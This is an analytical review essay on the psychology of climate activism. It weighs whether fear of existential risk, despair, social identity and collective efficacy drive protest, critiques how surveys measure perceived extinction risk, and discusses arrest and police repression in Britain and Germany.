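People also greatly overestimate how many others have given up. The Canadians in the survey guessed that 42% of the population were doomers. Someone who believes this may expect few allies and conclude that collective action will fail, even if they aren't fatalistic about the climate themselves. Prominent pessimists may add to this impression. In July 2025 the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki declared the fight against climate change lost, and about 18% of those surveyed remembered the headline. Their most common reactions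 were frustration, helplessness and anxiety, but 54% of those who had come across it also discussed it with others. Ross ends by calling for research on whether climate doom affects collective mobilisation, which suggests that little was known about it in 2025.

### Whether despair comes before inaction

A single survey of despair and protest can't show which came first. In *'We despair'*, Bird, Thomas and Wenzel (2024) developed a measure of "political despair", meaning despair about the political status quo. *When the Smoke Will Not Clear* (2025) reports three surveys of the same 871 people, in February, May and August 2020, after Australia's "black summer" bushfires.

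The study used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person. Some people are always gloomier than others and may differ from them in many other ways, so it is more useful to ask whether someone who feels more despair than usual in February is less willing than usual to act in May. There was little sign of this. The results fitted the reverse order better, with despair following collective climate action and poor well-being.

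Activism may itself lead to despair, since people who spend a summer campaigning and watch the government carry on as before have more reason to despair than people who never tried. If so, the despair that a survey finds among experienced activists is a harmful effect of their activism. The study does not prove that despair is harmless, because it covered six unusual months in one country, with a pandemic starting midway, and measured what people intended to do rather than what they did. But it tests the discouragement view more directly than any of the experiments on scepticism, and gives that view little support.

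Another kind of fatalism concerns human nature. Popular accounts of climate inaction often say that evolution left people unable to respond to distant, abstract threats. *Wired to fail?* describes a large randomised experiment, planned for spring 2026, to test whether this explanation is self-fulfilling. Participants read a text that presents inaction as a product of human psychology, a text about successful climate mobilisation, or an unrelated text. The researchers then measure fatalism, collective efficacy, support for policies and intentions to act. The abstract, for a conference session in August 2026, gives no results.

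### Grave danger and unavoidable danger

The main reply to the discouragement view is that it confuses the belief that climate change may well kill everyone with the belief that people can no longer stop it. A person can hold the first belief without the second, as Extinction Rebellion more or less did at its launch. Some surveys ask people whether they agree that "humanity is doomed", a phrase that doesn't clearly distinguish between the two.

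In YouGov's survey of 1,126 American citizens, a quarter thought it very or somewhat likely that climate change will cause human extinction, while 9% were fatalists who thought it too late to avoid the worst effects. The most common view, at 40%, was that people can still avoid the worst effects but only with drastic changes. Most of those who expected extinction were therefore not fatalists (at least 16 of every 25, even if all the fatalists expected extinction), although some may have had no opinion on whether it was too late.

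Expecting failure is also different from thinking it unavoidable, and much more common. Kennedy and Pula (2026), in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in March 2026. About six in ten said that the world's countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. Among Democrats and those who lean towards the party, the share rose from 51% in 2022 to 69%. In the same survey, 87% of this group said that the federal government was doing too little about climate change. Because 69 and 87 add up to 156, at least 56% of the group must expect the world to do too little and still want their own government to do more.

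This counts against the view that pessimism makes people stop caring, but it isn't evidence that pessimists will protest. Telling a pollster that the government should do more takes far less effort than protesting. Kennedy and Pula found that, among Americans who saw at least some harm from climate change, far fewer thought ordinary people could make a big difference than thought large companies or the federal government could. In all 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, the share of people who agree that "individuals like me" will be failing future generations if they do not act fell. Yet on average across the 31 countries in the 2026 survey, people who reject the idea that it is too late still outnumber those who accept it by almost two to one. Many people seem to feel less responsible for solving the problem than they did, even though they still think it can be solved.

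## The view that identity and a sense of efficacy matter more

A lack of concern can't explain why so few people become climate activists. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026) write in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* that most people in the world are concerned about climate change and motivated to act but remain inactive. They cite an estimate that fewer than 0.01% of people take part in grassroots advocacy or activism. That figure is so low that it probably leaves out anyone who has only been on a march or two. But even if it were a hundred times higher, a concern that most people share could not by itself explain why fewer than 1% act on it.

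Many social psychologists think people who are alarmed about the climate are more likely to become activists if they have ties to a group and believe it can achieve something. Suppose two students, Mira and Paul, are equally alarmed. Mira has flatmates in a group planning a blockade, thinks of its members as "us", and saw them stop a coal delivery last spring. Paul knows nobody in the group and doubts that blockades achieve anything. Mira will probably go, Paul probably won't, and frightening them more would change little.

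Concern varies in degree, though, and the people who protest may be the most concerned. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (2026) analyses survey answers from nearly 2,000 people in the UK. With age, gender and education held equal, people one standard deviation higher in concern were 0.44 standard deviations higher in how likely they were to engage in activism. This link is strong, but the regression included no measure of activist identity or efficacy, so it can't show whether concern itself or something associated with it explains the link.

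### The social identity model of collective action

The best-known theory behind this view is the social identity model of collective action. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an integrative social identity model of collective action*, based it on 182 results from earlier research on protest. The model has three parts: social identity, perceived injustice and collective efficacy. Social identity is a person's sense of belonging to a group. Perceived injustice is the belief that the group suffers an unfair disadvantage, along with the anger this causes.

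In the model, identity makes people more willing to act, both directly and by strengthening the other two motives. Because Mira thinks of the activists as "us", she takes it personally when the government ignores them, and she has seen what they can do together. The resulting anger and confidence give her further reasons to go.

The model grew out of research on conflict between groups, and it does not include perceived danger. Climate change is less clearly a conflict of that kind. Brügger, Gubler and colleagues (2020), in *Social Identity and Risk Perception Explain Participation*, point out that researchers have not yet established which groups matter most to climate activists, or whether activists need an opponent.

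The most recent meta-analysis of the model, Agostini and van Zomeren's *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage* (2021), is much larger than the original. It combined 1,235 effects from 403 samples, with 123,707 participants in total. It also added a fourth motive, moral conviction, which means seeing a cause as a matter of right and wrong. Its online supplement gives separate average correlations for intentions and for behaviour, such as signing a petition or reporting past protests.

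| Motive | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Moral conviction | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Injustice | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Based on squared correlations, efficacy accounts for 16% of the variation in people's intentions but only about 6% of the variation in their behaviour. For identity, the figures are 18% and 9%. Moral conviction shows the smallest drop from intentions to behaviour, although only ten results link it to behaviour.

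When Agostini and van Zomeren added injustice and efficacy to their statistical model, the direct effect of identity on collective action fell from 0.42 to 0.14. This fits the idea that identity affects action largely through injustice and efficacy. All four motives, including moral conviction, explained only about 27% of the differences between people. Identity was a weaker predictor of action that included violence (0.26) than of non-violent action (0.41). A blockade need not be violent, but findings about marches and petitions may not apply fully to more confrontational protest.

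Only 6 of the 264 results for identity and 7 of the 216 for efficacy come from studies that can show cause and effect. Their averages, 0.39 and 0.40, are about the same as in the other studies, but with so few results the true values could be much lower or higher.

### The Swiss youth climate strikes

To compare perceived danger with identity, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Brügger and colleagues did this between May and September 2019 with 4,057 people aged 14 to 25 in German-speaking Switzerland. They emailed about 450 schools and, to reach enough strikers, also asked members of climate strike networks to share the survey on WhatsApp. About 35% of respondents had taken part in a strike. The survey relied on people's own reports of whether they had taken part, which are better evidence than stated intentions.

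The researchers measured perceived danger with three kinds of question, none of which mentioned human survival. Respondents rated how worried they were about climate change and how far they agreed that it is the most important problem "we face at the moment". They also used a sliding scale to rate how badly climate change would affect their own area, other parts of the world, people their age, future generations, and plants and animals if emissions were not cut early.

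The survey measured identity by having respondents rate four statements about their ties to climate strikers, including one about having a lot in common with them. It measured efficacy by asking whether strikes work and whether young people can achieve more climate protection together. Answers to the two sets were so similar that the researchers combined them. The survey also covered anger, pride and moral conviction.

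The analysis used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether someone had been on a strike. Each coefficient can be converted into the number by which the odds of having taken part multiply when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation and everything else stays equal. (The published table labels the coefficients "odds ratios", but some are negative, which an odds ratio can't be.)

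| Measure | Non-strikers' average | Strikers' average | Coefficient | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (1–6) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 1.40 | 4.1 |
| Efficacy (1–6) | 4.1 | 5.1 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| Worry (1–5) | 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Urgency (1–6) | 4.1 | 5.0 | −0.18 | 0.8 |
| Severity (0–100) | 64.8 | 75.1 | −0.22 | 0.8 |

For a young person with a 35% chance of having been on a strike, an increase of one standard deviation in worry raises that chance to 44%, compared with 48% for efficacy and 69% for identity. Education also mattered more than worry, multiplying the odds by 1.8. Anger, pride and moral conviction had no detectable effect of their own, although anger is an important part of the social identity model.

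The negative coefficients for urgency and severity don't show that a sense of danger discourages people from striking. Strikers scored higher than non-strikers on both, and both coefficients were positive when the analysis included only the measures of danger. Brügger and colleagues think the coefficients most likely changed sign because the predictors overlap so much.

The researchers also compared how well each set of measures explained participation, using a pseudo-R², which is roughly equivalent to the share of differences explained. It was 0.26 for the measures of danger alone and 0.47 for identity, efficacy, anger, pride and moral conviction. Combining all of these with age, gender and education raised it only to 0.50, so danger added little once the other measures were included. Danger was still a fairly good predictor by itself, but identity and the related measures accounted for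 most of what it predicted.

### Activists who stay and activists who leave

Comparing activists with people who have never protested tends to make identity look important, because most people who have never protested have never felt part of a climate group either. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* by comparing people who have all been activists. In 2022, they interviewed 35 young volunteers from three Californian climate organisations for about an hour each. Eighteen were still going to meetings, and 17 had been inactive for at least three months.

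The researchers sorted what people said into 61 specific reasons and obstacles, then grouped these into broader psychological factors. Seventeen of the 18 people who had stayed gave a reason connected with collective efficacy, compared with 9 of the 17 who had left. Nine of the leavers and 4 of the stayers mentioned obstacles connected with collective identity, such as a lack of community or conflict between members. These were the largest differences between the groups, but neither was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.065 for efficacy and 0.601 for identity).

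The efficacy result is also inconsistent with the study's published list of reasons. The result combines four of them: a general belief that people can make a difference together, faith in the organisation, agreement with its strategy, and celebrating wins. In the list, a larger share of leavers than of stayers mentioned each of the four. Ten leavers mentioned the general belief, so the combined count for leavers should be at least ten, but the study reports 53%, which is nine. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that efficacy keeps people in a movement.

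Fear may do more to draw people into climate activism than to keep them there. Twelve of the 17 leavers said climate anxiety had motivated them, compared with 6 of the 18 stayers. Six leavers and one stayer described a sense of doom as an obstacle. The researchers did not test these particular differences, and with 61 items to compare, a few large gaps will appear by chance. People can also misjudge why they left. More stayers than leavers complained of burnout (14 against 9), even though it seems an obvious reason to leave.

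Some people carried on without expecting to win. Half of the stayers and about half of the leavers said they acted because it was right, whether or not it would succeed. One former activist recalled, "I lost hope and was still involved for over a year after that." Twenty of the 35 said being involved eased their climate anxiety. Researchers have since tried combining such emotional benefits with collective efficacy in a campaign message. Several leavers had moved to other causes, such as union organising, rather than giving up activism.

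### Whether people act more once they believe that action works

Raising people's sense of efficacy does not always lead to more activism, though it should if efficacy makes people act. *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action* (2022), by Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, describes a 12-week programme of videos that raised participants' collective efficacy and their confidence in their own abilities, but not their attendance at activist events, which the researchers observed directly. In interviews, participants suggested that meeting online had deprived them of the social contact they wanted.

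In a 2026 study by Castiglione, Brick and colleagues, 31 students in Amsterdam who were not yet active on climate attended an in-person course, with weekly three-hour sessions for six weeks. They learned about successful movements, planned campaigns and met activists. They reported their climate actions every evening for two weeks before the course, two weeks after it, and two more weeks three months later. Compared with 27 students who did not take the course, they became more confident in collective action and did more activism. Their sense of connection with other environmentalists did not rise detectably.

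This counts somewhat against the idea that people must feel part of a movement before they do anything for it. Three months later, the students' collective efficacy was still higher than before the course, but their activism was not, which suggests that efficacy alone doesn't sustain activism. The follow-up fell in the summer holidays, and students said they had lost momentum after the group separated. The researchers could not assign students to the course at random, and more than half of the 130 people they recruited dropped out or supplied too little data. The course also made students more emotionally engaged and more convinced that climate change is serious, so the temporary increase in activism can't be attributed to efficacy alone.

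### Whether identity is too close to activism to explain it

In the first of the German surveys by Uysal and colleagues, activist identity had a correlation of 0.72 with willingness to take part in collective action, which is so high that the two sets of questions may partly measure the same thing. Someone who agrees with the statement "I identify myself as a climate activist" has come close to saying that they take part in climate activism. A belief about the fate of humanity does not overlap with activism in this way, so comparing the two as predictors is not quite fair.

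The Swiss questions are less circular, because a young person can have a lot in common with strikers without ever having joined a strike. But the survey asked whether people had taken part before it asked how they felt about strikers, and anyone who had just said yes would have found it hard to deny having something in common with them.

The kind of group also makes a large difference. In *Climate change action as a project of identity* (2021), Vesely, Masson and colleagues pooled studies of environmentally friendly behaviour. Identification with groups that people associate with such behaviour had a correlation of 0.51 with what people did, compared with 0.15 for groups unconnected with the environment. The stronger correlation could come from the group's influence or from similarity between the questions about identity and behaviour. These pooled figures may not apply to protest, because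 much environmentally friendly behaviour is private. *Correlates of Collective Behavioral Engagement* describes a 2018 study in which such behaviour was almost unrelated to support for climate policies, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.19.

However, overlap can't explain the whole link between identity and protest. The 403 samples in Agostini and van Zomeren's meta-analysis include studies of women protesting against discrimination, and a woman can identify with other women without having protested. Across all kinds of group, identity still correlated with behaviour at 0.30. That figure is probably a better guide to how much identity matters than the 0.72 from the German survey.

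### Whether danger or identity comes first

A sense of danger may lead people to identify with activists in the first place. Paul might read about the collapse of ice sheets, look for people as alarmed as he is, and find them in the group his fellow student already belongs to. After a few meetings, he calls himself an activist.

In the encapsulated model of social identity in collective action, a rival to the social identity model, people first see an injustice and believe that they can do something about it, and a shared identity then forms around those beliefs. Thomas, Mavor and McGarty (2012), in *Social identities facilitate and encapsulate action-relevant constructs*, tested both models on three samples with 305 people in total. Both fitted the data well even though they put these events in opposite orders, so good fit can't show which order is right. *Climate change boredom* (2026)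 puts identity first, treating environmental identity as a cause of worry and worry as a cause of the intention to act.

In the Swiss analysis that included only the measures of danger, an increase of one standard deviation in worry was associated with 2.7 times the odds of having been on a strike. Controlling for identity and the other variables reduced this to 1.4 times. If worry led young people to identify with strikers, the lower figure leaves out part of worry's effect. If striking made them more worried, even the lower figure may be too high. Brügger and colleagues accept that striking could increase both people's sense of risk and their identification with other strikers, and they recommend experiments or repeated surveys to test this.

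*Testing the Social Identity Model of Collective Action Longitudinally* (Thomas, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2020) provides good evidence, from repeated surveys on other issues, that identity can precede support for protest. It used a nationally representative panel with 2,574 members of disadvantaged groups and 13,367 members of advantaged ones. People who identified more strongly with their group later became more aware of injustice, more confident in collective action and more supportive of it. The increase in perceived injustice helped explain the link between identity and later support, but the increase in efficacy did not. The study provides little evidence about whether alarm over the climate precedes identity, because its model did not include perceived danger and the groups were not made up of climate activists.

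Identity may also affect what activists count as success. *If it matters for the group then it matters to me* followed activists who opposed the Iraq war. At the start, those who identified more strongly as activists had firmer intentions to protest, partly because they had more faith that protest would work. After the movement failed to bring the troops home, the people with a strong activist identity placed less importance on influencing the government's decisions. A climate activist who made a similar adjustment could keep protesting for years while answering in surveys that protest is unlikely to stop climate change.

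## How perceived existential risk is measured

Comparisons of perceived danger with activist identity depend on how researchers measure each. The questions about identity are flawed because they come close to asking people whether they are activists, and many of the questions meant to measure perceived existential risk are about something else. Researchers have used much the same label for questions about the extinction of species, the extinction of humans, whether humanity is "doomed" and whether the world will end.

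Uysal and colleagues used the same scale in all four of their German studies to measure what they call the "future existential risk of climate crisis". The studies had 1,027 participants in total, most of them students. American pollsters have asked about human extinction directly. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2017), from the George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, reports a survey in which 1,266 adults used a slider to estimate the likelihood of human extinction as a percentage. In December 2025, YouGov asked people whether human extinction was likely.

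The question about doom comes from *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (2021), by Caroline Hickman and colleagues, who surveyed 1,000 people aged 16 to 25 in each of ten countries. Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues asked 15,793 Americans of the same ages a revised version in *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (2024). *End of world beliefs are common*, by Matthew Billet and colleagues, describes a scale of belief in the end of the world, which they tested on 1,409 Americans after six pilot studies.

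| Source | What people judged | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uysal and colleagues, studies 1–3 | Likelihood of "the global climate crisis causing the extinction of species", and that it "will have a negative impact on people's lives in the coming years" | 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely) | Averages of 4.50 and 4.29 in the first two studies |
| Uysal and colleagues, study 4 | The same two, plus the likelihood of the crisis "destroying the vast majority of vital resources in the world" | 1 to 5 | Alpha of 0.65 (a measure of consistency) |
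| George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication | Likelihood that "global warming will cause humans to become extinct" | 0% to 100% | Mean 37%, median 31% |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Likelihood that climate change will cause the extinction of the human race | Very likely to not at all likely | 25% very or somewhat likely |
| Hickman and colleagues | Whether climate change makes you think that "humanity is doomed" | Yes or no | About 56% yes |
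| Lewandowski and colleagues | How much climate change makes you think "humanity is doomed" | Not at all to extremely | 63% at least moderately |
| Billet and colleagues | Whether the world will end in your lifetime | Yes or no | About a third yes |

### What the German questions leave out

Neither of the two original German questions is about human extinction. "The extinction of species" most naturally refers to animals and plants, and "a negative impact on people's lives" could include minor harms, such as a higher water bill, as well as severe ones, such as famine.

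Suppose Clara, a biology student, is certain that warming will wipe out some frogs and corals and that droughts will hurt farmers within a few years. She also thinks human extinction is impossible, because people could move towards the poles. She would answer 5 to both questions and get the highest possible score for perceived existential risk, but she would answer 0% on the American slider.

Emil thinks there is a 30% chance that climate change will end humanity in a century or two, through wars and crop failures, but he expects the next few years to be fairly ordinary. He answers 5 on the item about the species and 3 on the item about the coming years, for an average of 4. Clara therefore scores higher than Emil, although only Emil thinks humanity is in danger.

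The question about vital resources, which the researchers added in the fourth study, concerns something much closer to an existential catastrophe. If Clara gives it 2 and Emil gives it 4, both now average 4. Their scores are no longer in the wrong order, but the scale still doesn't distinguish between them.

Uysal and colleagues define the risk as "expectations of environmental catastrophes happening in the future", which is far looser than the philosophers' definition. Their questions fit an existential threat in the loose sense better than existential risk in the strict sense. Even by their own definition, though, a negative impact on people's lives is not necessarily a catastrophe.

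### Whether the questions belong together

Researchers who average several questions into one score usually check that people answer them consistently. The two German questions had correlations of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.65 in the first three studies. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts the correlation r between two questions into an estimate of the reliability of their average, which here is 0.80, 0.74 and 0.79. This means that roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variation in scores is noise. Many researchers accept any reliability above 0.7, so these values are respectable for a two-question scale.

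For the three-question version, the researchers reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.65, which is an estimate of the scale's reliability. Adding a question normally raises alpha. If the third question had agreed with the other two as well as they agreed with each other, alpha would have been about 0.85.

An alpha of 0.65 for three questions implies an average correlation between them of about 0.38. If the two old questions still correlated at about 0.63, the new one correlated at only about 0.26 with each of them. This calculation is rough, and the old questions may have correlated less strongly in the fourth sample. But it suggests that the question closest to an existential catastrophe correlated least with the rest of the scale, as we would expect if many people answered like Clara.

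Consistency also doesn't show that a scale measures what it is named for. Anyone who takes climate change seriously will probably answer "very likely" to both of the original questions, and that alone will make the answers correlate well.

### The ceiling

The average scores of 4.50 and 4.29 are close to the maximum of 5. In the first study, the mean and standard deviation (0.73) imply that at least a quarter of respondents had the top score, and the real share was probably much higher. Because of this ceiling effect, the scale can't distinguish between top scorers who expect coral reefs to disappear and those who expect human extinction.

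The differences that remain are mostly between people who are sure that climate change will do harm and people who are less sure. The scale predicts willingness to join non-confrontational action in the first two German studies, but this provides very little evidence about whether people who are sure of harm are more willing to join if they also fear for human survival.

A ceiling also tends to make correlations smaller, because people who really differ get similar scores. The German questions about arrest and police violence had averages of about 2.5 and more spread, so they did not have this problem. Comparing how well the two risks predict activism therefore tends to disadvantage the measure with the ceiling.

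Uysal and colleagues also suggest that concern in Germany is already too high for their articles to change it easily. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because scores in the third study had room to move in both directions. The average was 3.93 among people who read the more alarming article and 3.87 among those who read the reassuring one, about a point below the top of the scale. This sample placed itself further to the political right than the other three, which may be why it started lower. High concern also would not have prevented the reassuring article from lowering scores, which had nearly three points to fall.

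### How many people expect extinction

When Americans answered the slider question in 2017, 39% put the chance that global warming will cause human extinction at 50% or more, including 6% who put it at 90% or more. Another 26% put it below 10%. The median answer was 31%, about 300 times Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000. Ord's estimate covers only the next hundred years, but the slider question had no time limit, so some respondents may have been thinking of a very distant future.

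Many of the answers were probably guesses. They clustered in the bands that include 25%, 50% and 75%, which 14%, 14% and 11% of respondents chose, respectively, while only 4% chose the band from 30% to 39%. People with no particular figure in mind seem to have moved the slider a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way along.

YouGov asked people to rate likelihood in words rather than numbers. In its April 2022 survey of 1,000 Americans, 31% called human extinction very or somewhat likely. By December 2025 this had fallen to 25%, a drop only slightly larger than the two surveys' margins of error could produce by chance. In the 2022 survey, 36% thought it likely that Earth would become uninhabitable for all life, more than the share who thought human extinction likely. These results seem inconsistent, since humans could not live on such a planet either. YouGov suggested that some people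 expect humanity to survive elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that some respondents used both questions to say that climate change is very bad.

A quarter is probably the best current estimate of the share of American adults who say climate change is likely to cause human extinction. It is unclear how many of them would give the same answer after thinking about it for ten minutes.

### What "doomed" means

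Far more people agree that humanity is "doomed". Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* gives the overall figure from the 2021 survey as 56%. *Planetary health and mental health* gives 55%, with a range from 43% in Finland to 74% in India. The American figure of 63% came two years later. Wording can explain only part of the gap between that figure and YouGov's 25%, because the respondents behind the 63% were aged 16 to 25 and were not a representative sample.

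The format makes agreement easy. The question began "Does climate change make you think that…", and the six endings Ritchie lists are all negative. Someone who has had one of these thoughts can truthfully say yes without believing it. Ritchie warns that people may feel led towards an answer or reply without much reflection, but adds from experience that many young people do mean their answers.

Lewandowski and colleagues replaced most of the yes-or-no answers with five-point scales and counted "moderately" and above as agreement. Answering "moderately" to the statement that humanity is doomed makes more sense as a report of how often or how strongly someone has the thought than as a forecast.

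Other answers in the same survey suggest that most of these respondents had not given up. Nearly 73% said they were likely to vote for candidates who support aggressive climate policies. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, more than half of those who said humanity was doomed must also have said this. Voting doesn't require much hope, but someone who took "doomed" literally would have little reason to care about climate policy.

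### The end of the world

Questions about the end of the world are even less precise. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people mean human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the destruction of the planet by a comet or a solar flare. None of these has to involve the climate. Billet's third of Americans who expect to see the end would include people who expect God to end the world soon and replace it with a better one. Such beliefs are common. In 2022 the Pew Research Center reported that about four in ten American adults thought the end times had already begun.

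Earlier research usually treated apocalyptic beliefs as a single thing, mostly whether people thought the end was near, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Billet and colleagues' scale measures five dimensions of these beliefs: how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether divine forces will cause it, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad (UBC Psychology, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*).

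Americans who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it perceived more risk from global threats and supported more extreme action against them. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention. A single question about whether the world is ending would have combined the two groups, and their opposite tendencies could have cancelled out.

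These results are weak evidence about climate activism because the study asked about five kinds of global risk, and failure to limit climate change was one example within the environmental kind, alongside natural disasters. The reported results don't establish Billet's claim, in the same press release, that dread of climate apocalypse "undermines young people's motivation" to tackle climate change. If anything, the finding about people who blame humans is evidence for the opposite.

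### Likelihood, severity, timing and preventability

A belief about danger has several parts, even when everyone understands the question the same way. YouGov asked about some of these parts separately in December 2025.

| What the question was about | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Human extinction is very or somewhat likely | 25% |
| Severity for the world | A large amount of harm in the next 50 years | 41% |
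| Severity for oneself | A large amount of harm in the next 50 years | 16% |
| Timing | I will see catastrophic impacts in my lifetime | 47% |
| Preventability | It is too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% |
| Distress | I experience distress, such as anxiety or grief, over climate change | 23% |

The same people answered these questions in the same week, but agreement ranged from 9% to 47% depending on the question. A newspaper could accurately use the survey to report either that nearly half of Americans foresee catastrophe or that few have lost hope. Nearly twice as many people expected "catastrophic" impacts as thought extinction likely, so many of those who expected catastrophe must think humanity would survive it.

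The German scale mixes likelihood with severity because it averages the chances of outcomes that differ enormously in how bad they are. It refers to timing only through the phrase "in the coming years". The fourth German study varied how soon its articles said the destructive effects of climate change would arrive, but it checked whether readers had noticed by using the three questions in the table above, two of which contain no date. A reader could have fully believed what the article said about timing without changing their answers to those two questions.

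The two American questions about human extinction are the cleanest of the set because they concern the likelihood of a single outcome. But they don't specify a date or what governments will do in the meantime. Two people who agree completely about the danger could therefore answer 40% and 5% because the first assumes that nobody cuts emissions and the second assumes that everybody does.

The survey item "Humanity is doomed" combines the beliefs that the outcome is terrible, that it is likely, and perhaps that nobody can prevent it. The last belief makes the item a poor measure for testing whether perceived danger moves people to act. If people who agree with the item are less willing to protest, the reason could be either the danger they perceive or their fatalism.

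### Worry and climate anxiety

Worry is a feeling and can differ greatly from a judgement of risk. In the George Mason survey, 39% of Americans gave human extinction from global warming at least an even chance, but only 17% were "very worried" about global warming. More than half of those who gave extinction at least an even chance were therefore not "very worried". Perhaps they were thinking of a distant future, or perhaps the percentages meant little to them. Using one question as a substitute for the other would misclassify many people.

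In a British survey that linked climate concern to activism, Wolstenholme et al. (2026) measured concern separately from climate anxiety, which in the strict sense is distress severe enough to interfere with a person's life. Their concern scale averages four questions about how worried people are, how serious a threat climate change is to their family and to the UK, and how urgently it needs attention. The scale therefore mixes worry with severity and urgency, although people answered the four questions consistently (alpha 0.89).

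The researchers measured anxiety with six statements from the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, such as "Thinking about climate change makes it difficult for me to sleep". Respondents said how often each applied to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). The average was 1.74, compared with 3.34 for concern, and 37% of respondents answered "never" to all six statements. The researchers classed 14% as having high anxiety, but this only required an average above "rarely".

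People can also think that humanity is doomed without their daily lives being disrupted. In Finland, 43% of the young people in Hickman's survey said that humanity was doomed, but only 31% said that their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives, such as work, school or sleep. So at least a quarter of the Finns who thought humanity was doomed did not report such an effect.

Other researchers use "climate anxiety" more broadly, for anything from worry to shame or despair. *Climate change distress and impairment in Germany* used a broader set of questions and found that more than 69% of participants were sad that climate change makes people and animals suffer, and more than 43% were scared by the uncertainty about how it will progress. Participants could give either answer without having a view on how likely extinction is.

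This loose usage may help explain why studies of anxiety and action disagree. Wolstenholme et al. report that Ogunbode and colleagues found climate anxiety was associated with environmentally friendly behaviour in 25 of 32 countries, but with activism in only 12. Clayton and Karazsia, who created the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, found no link between climate anxiety and behaviour in two American studies. In Australian data, people who felt more anxious or afraid about climate change took less collective action. These results could reflect real differences between countries and kinds of behaviour, or they could differ because one study measured lost sleep and another measured ordinary fear.

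### What a sound measure would ask

A better measure would specify one outcome and a time frame in each question. Respondents could first estimate the chance that climate change will cause human extinction within the next hundred years. A second question would cover a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, which is also an existential risk in the strict sense. A third could cover the death of a quarter of the world's population, the threshold that Kemp and colleagues use for a global catastrophe. Anyone who rates extinction as more likely than the death of a quarter of humanity has misread the questions or isn't paying attention, so comparing these two answers would help detect careless responses.

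The answer options should distinguish between low probabilities as well as high ones. The published slider results put everyone from 0% to 9% in one band, which groups together people who think extinction is impossible, people who agree with Ord, and people who think the risk is 90 times greater than Ord does. A list of options running from "no chance" through "less than 1 in 1,000" and "1 in 100" to "more than 1 in 2", with a "don't know", would separate them. Many people find small probabilities hard to think about and take hints from the options they see, so it would be wise to give half the sample a different list. Researchers could also ask some respondents afterwards what they had in mind when answering and what they mean by "doomed", which would cost little.

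Surveys need to ask about worry and anxiety separately from beliefs about extinction, so that researchers can see whether those beliefs have any link with activism among people who are equally worried. The Swiss survey of school strikers at least asked about worry separately from severity.

The most useful change would be to ask respondents to estimate each chance twice, first assuming that countries keep their present policies and then assuming that they cut emissions sharply. Suppose Emil answers 30% and then 5%, and another student, Nora, answers 30% both times. A single question that assumed present policies would give them the same score, even though Emil thinks action could remove most of the risk and Nora thinks it would not reduce it. The view that danger mobilises people is about students like Emil, while the view that it discourages them is largely about students like Nora. None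 of the questions in the first table can distinguish between the two.

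## Whether the risk of arrest or police violence deters activists or provokes them

Survey questions about arrest are much clearer than questions about the end of humanity, because people know what an arrest is. Researchers in the German studies asked people how likely they were to be arrested or detained, and how likely they were to face police violence, if they joined a climate protest. Uysal and colleagues call this expectation present-day political risk.

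Several surveys of activists have found that those who expect or have experienced more punishment are more willing to protest. These surveys may understate deterrence, because they rarely include people who were frightened into staying at home.

### Climate protest and the law in Britain and Germany

Two recent laws have made climate protest riskier in Britain. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 gives the authorities more power to prevent protests they consider disruptive. It also lets prosecutors charge peaceful protesters with causing a public nuisance, which carries up to ten years in prison (Dono, Ayanian and Tausch, 2025, *A fight against all odds*). The Public Order Act 2023 targets disruptive tactics of the kind climate groups use. Between 2019 and 2024, 17% of protests in the UK led to arrests, compared with an international average of 6.3% (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch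 and colleagues, 2026, *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions*).

These percentages are shares of protests rather than of protesters. If police arrest ten people at a march of 5,000, the march counts as one that led to arrests, but the average marcher's chance of arrest was 1 in 500. People who sit down in the road face a much higher risk.

The British movement has changed in two ways since these laws began to appear. Extinction Rebellion UK announced a pause in publicly disruptive protest at the end of 2022, and Just Stop Oil, which was known for such protest, has disbanded. Some activists have turned to secret sabotage, where they are less likely to be caught on the spot. Tougher policing could explain both changes, but groups also change tactics when the old ones stop working.

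In Germany, most climate protests are peaceful and take place without police intervention. After activists began blocking traffic and targeting famous artworks, however, German authorities called for stricter measures and supported the use of force, and police used batons or pepper spray more often. The EU's counter-terrorism coordinator has been more restrained and does not consider the actions of Extinction Rebellion and Last Generation, a group that blocks roads in Germany, to be terrorism, but thinks such groups could radicalise (Molinario, Grzymała-Moszczyńska and colleagues, 2024, *Climate change activism and the risk of radicalization*).

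*The global criminalisation and repression of climate and environmental protest* (2025) lists pressures on activists that go beyond arrest: new laws, creative uses of old ones, police action, killings and disappearances, and public vilification. The news outlet ICT reported the paper's argument that legal risk both deters people and uses up a movement's resources. Money spent on lawyers can't go towards buses to the next protest, so legal risk can limit a group's activity even if none of its members is afraid.

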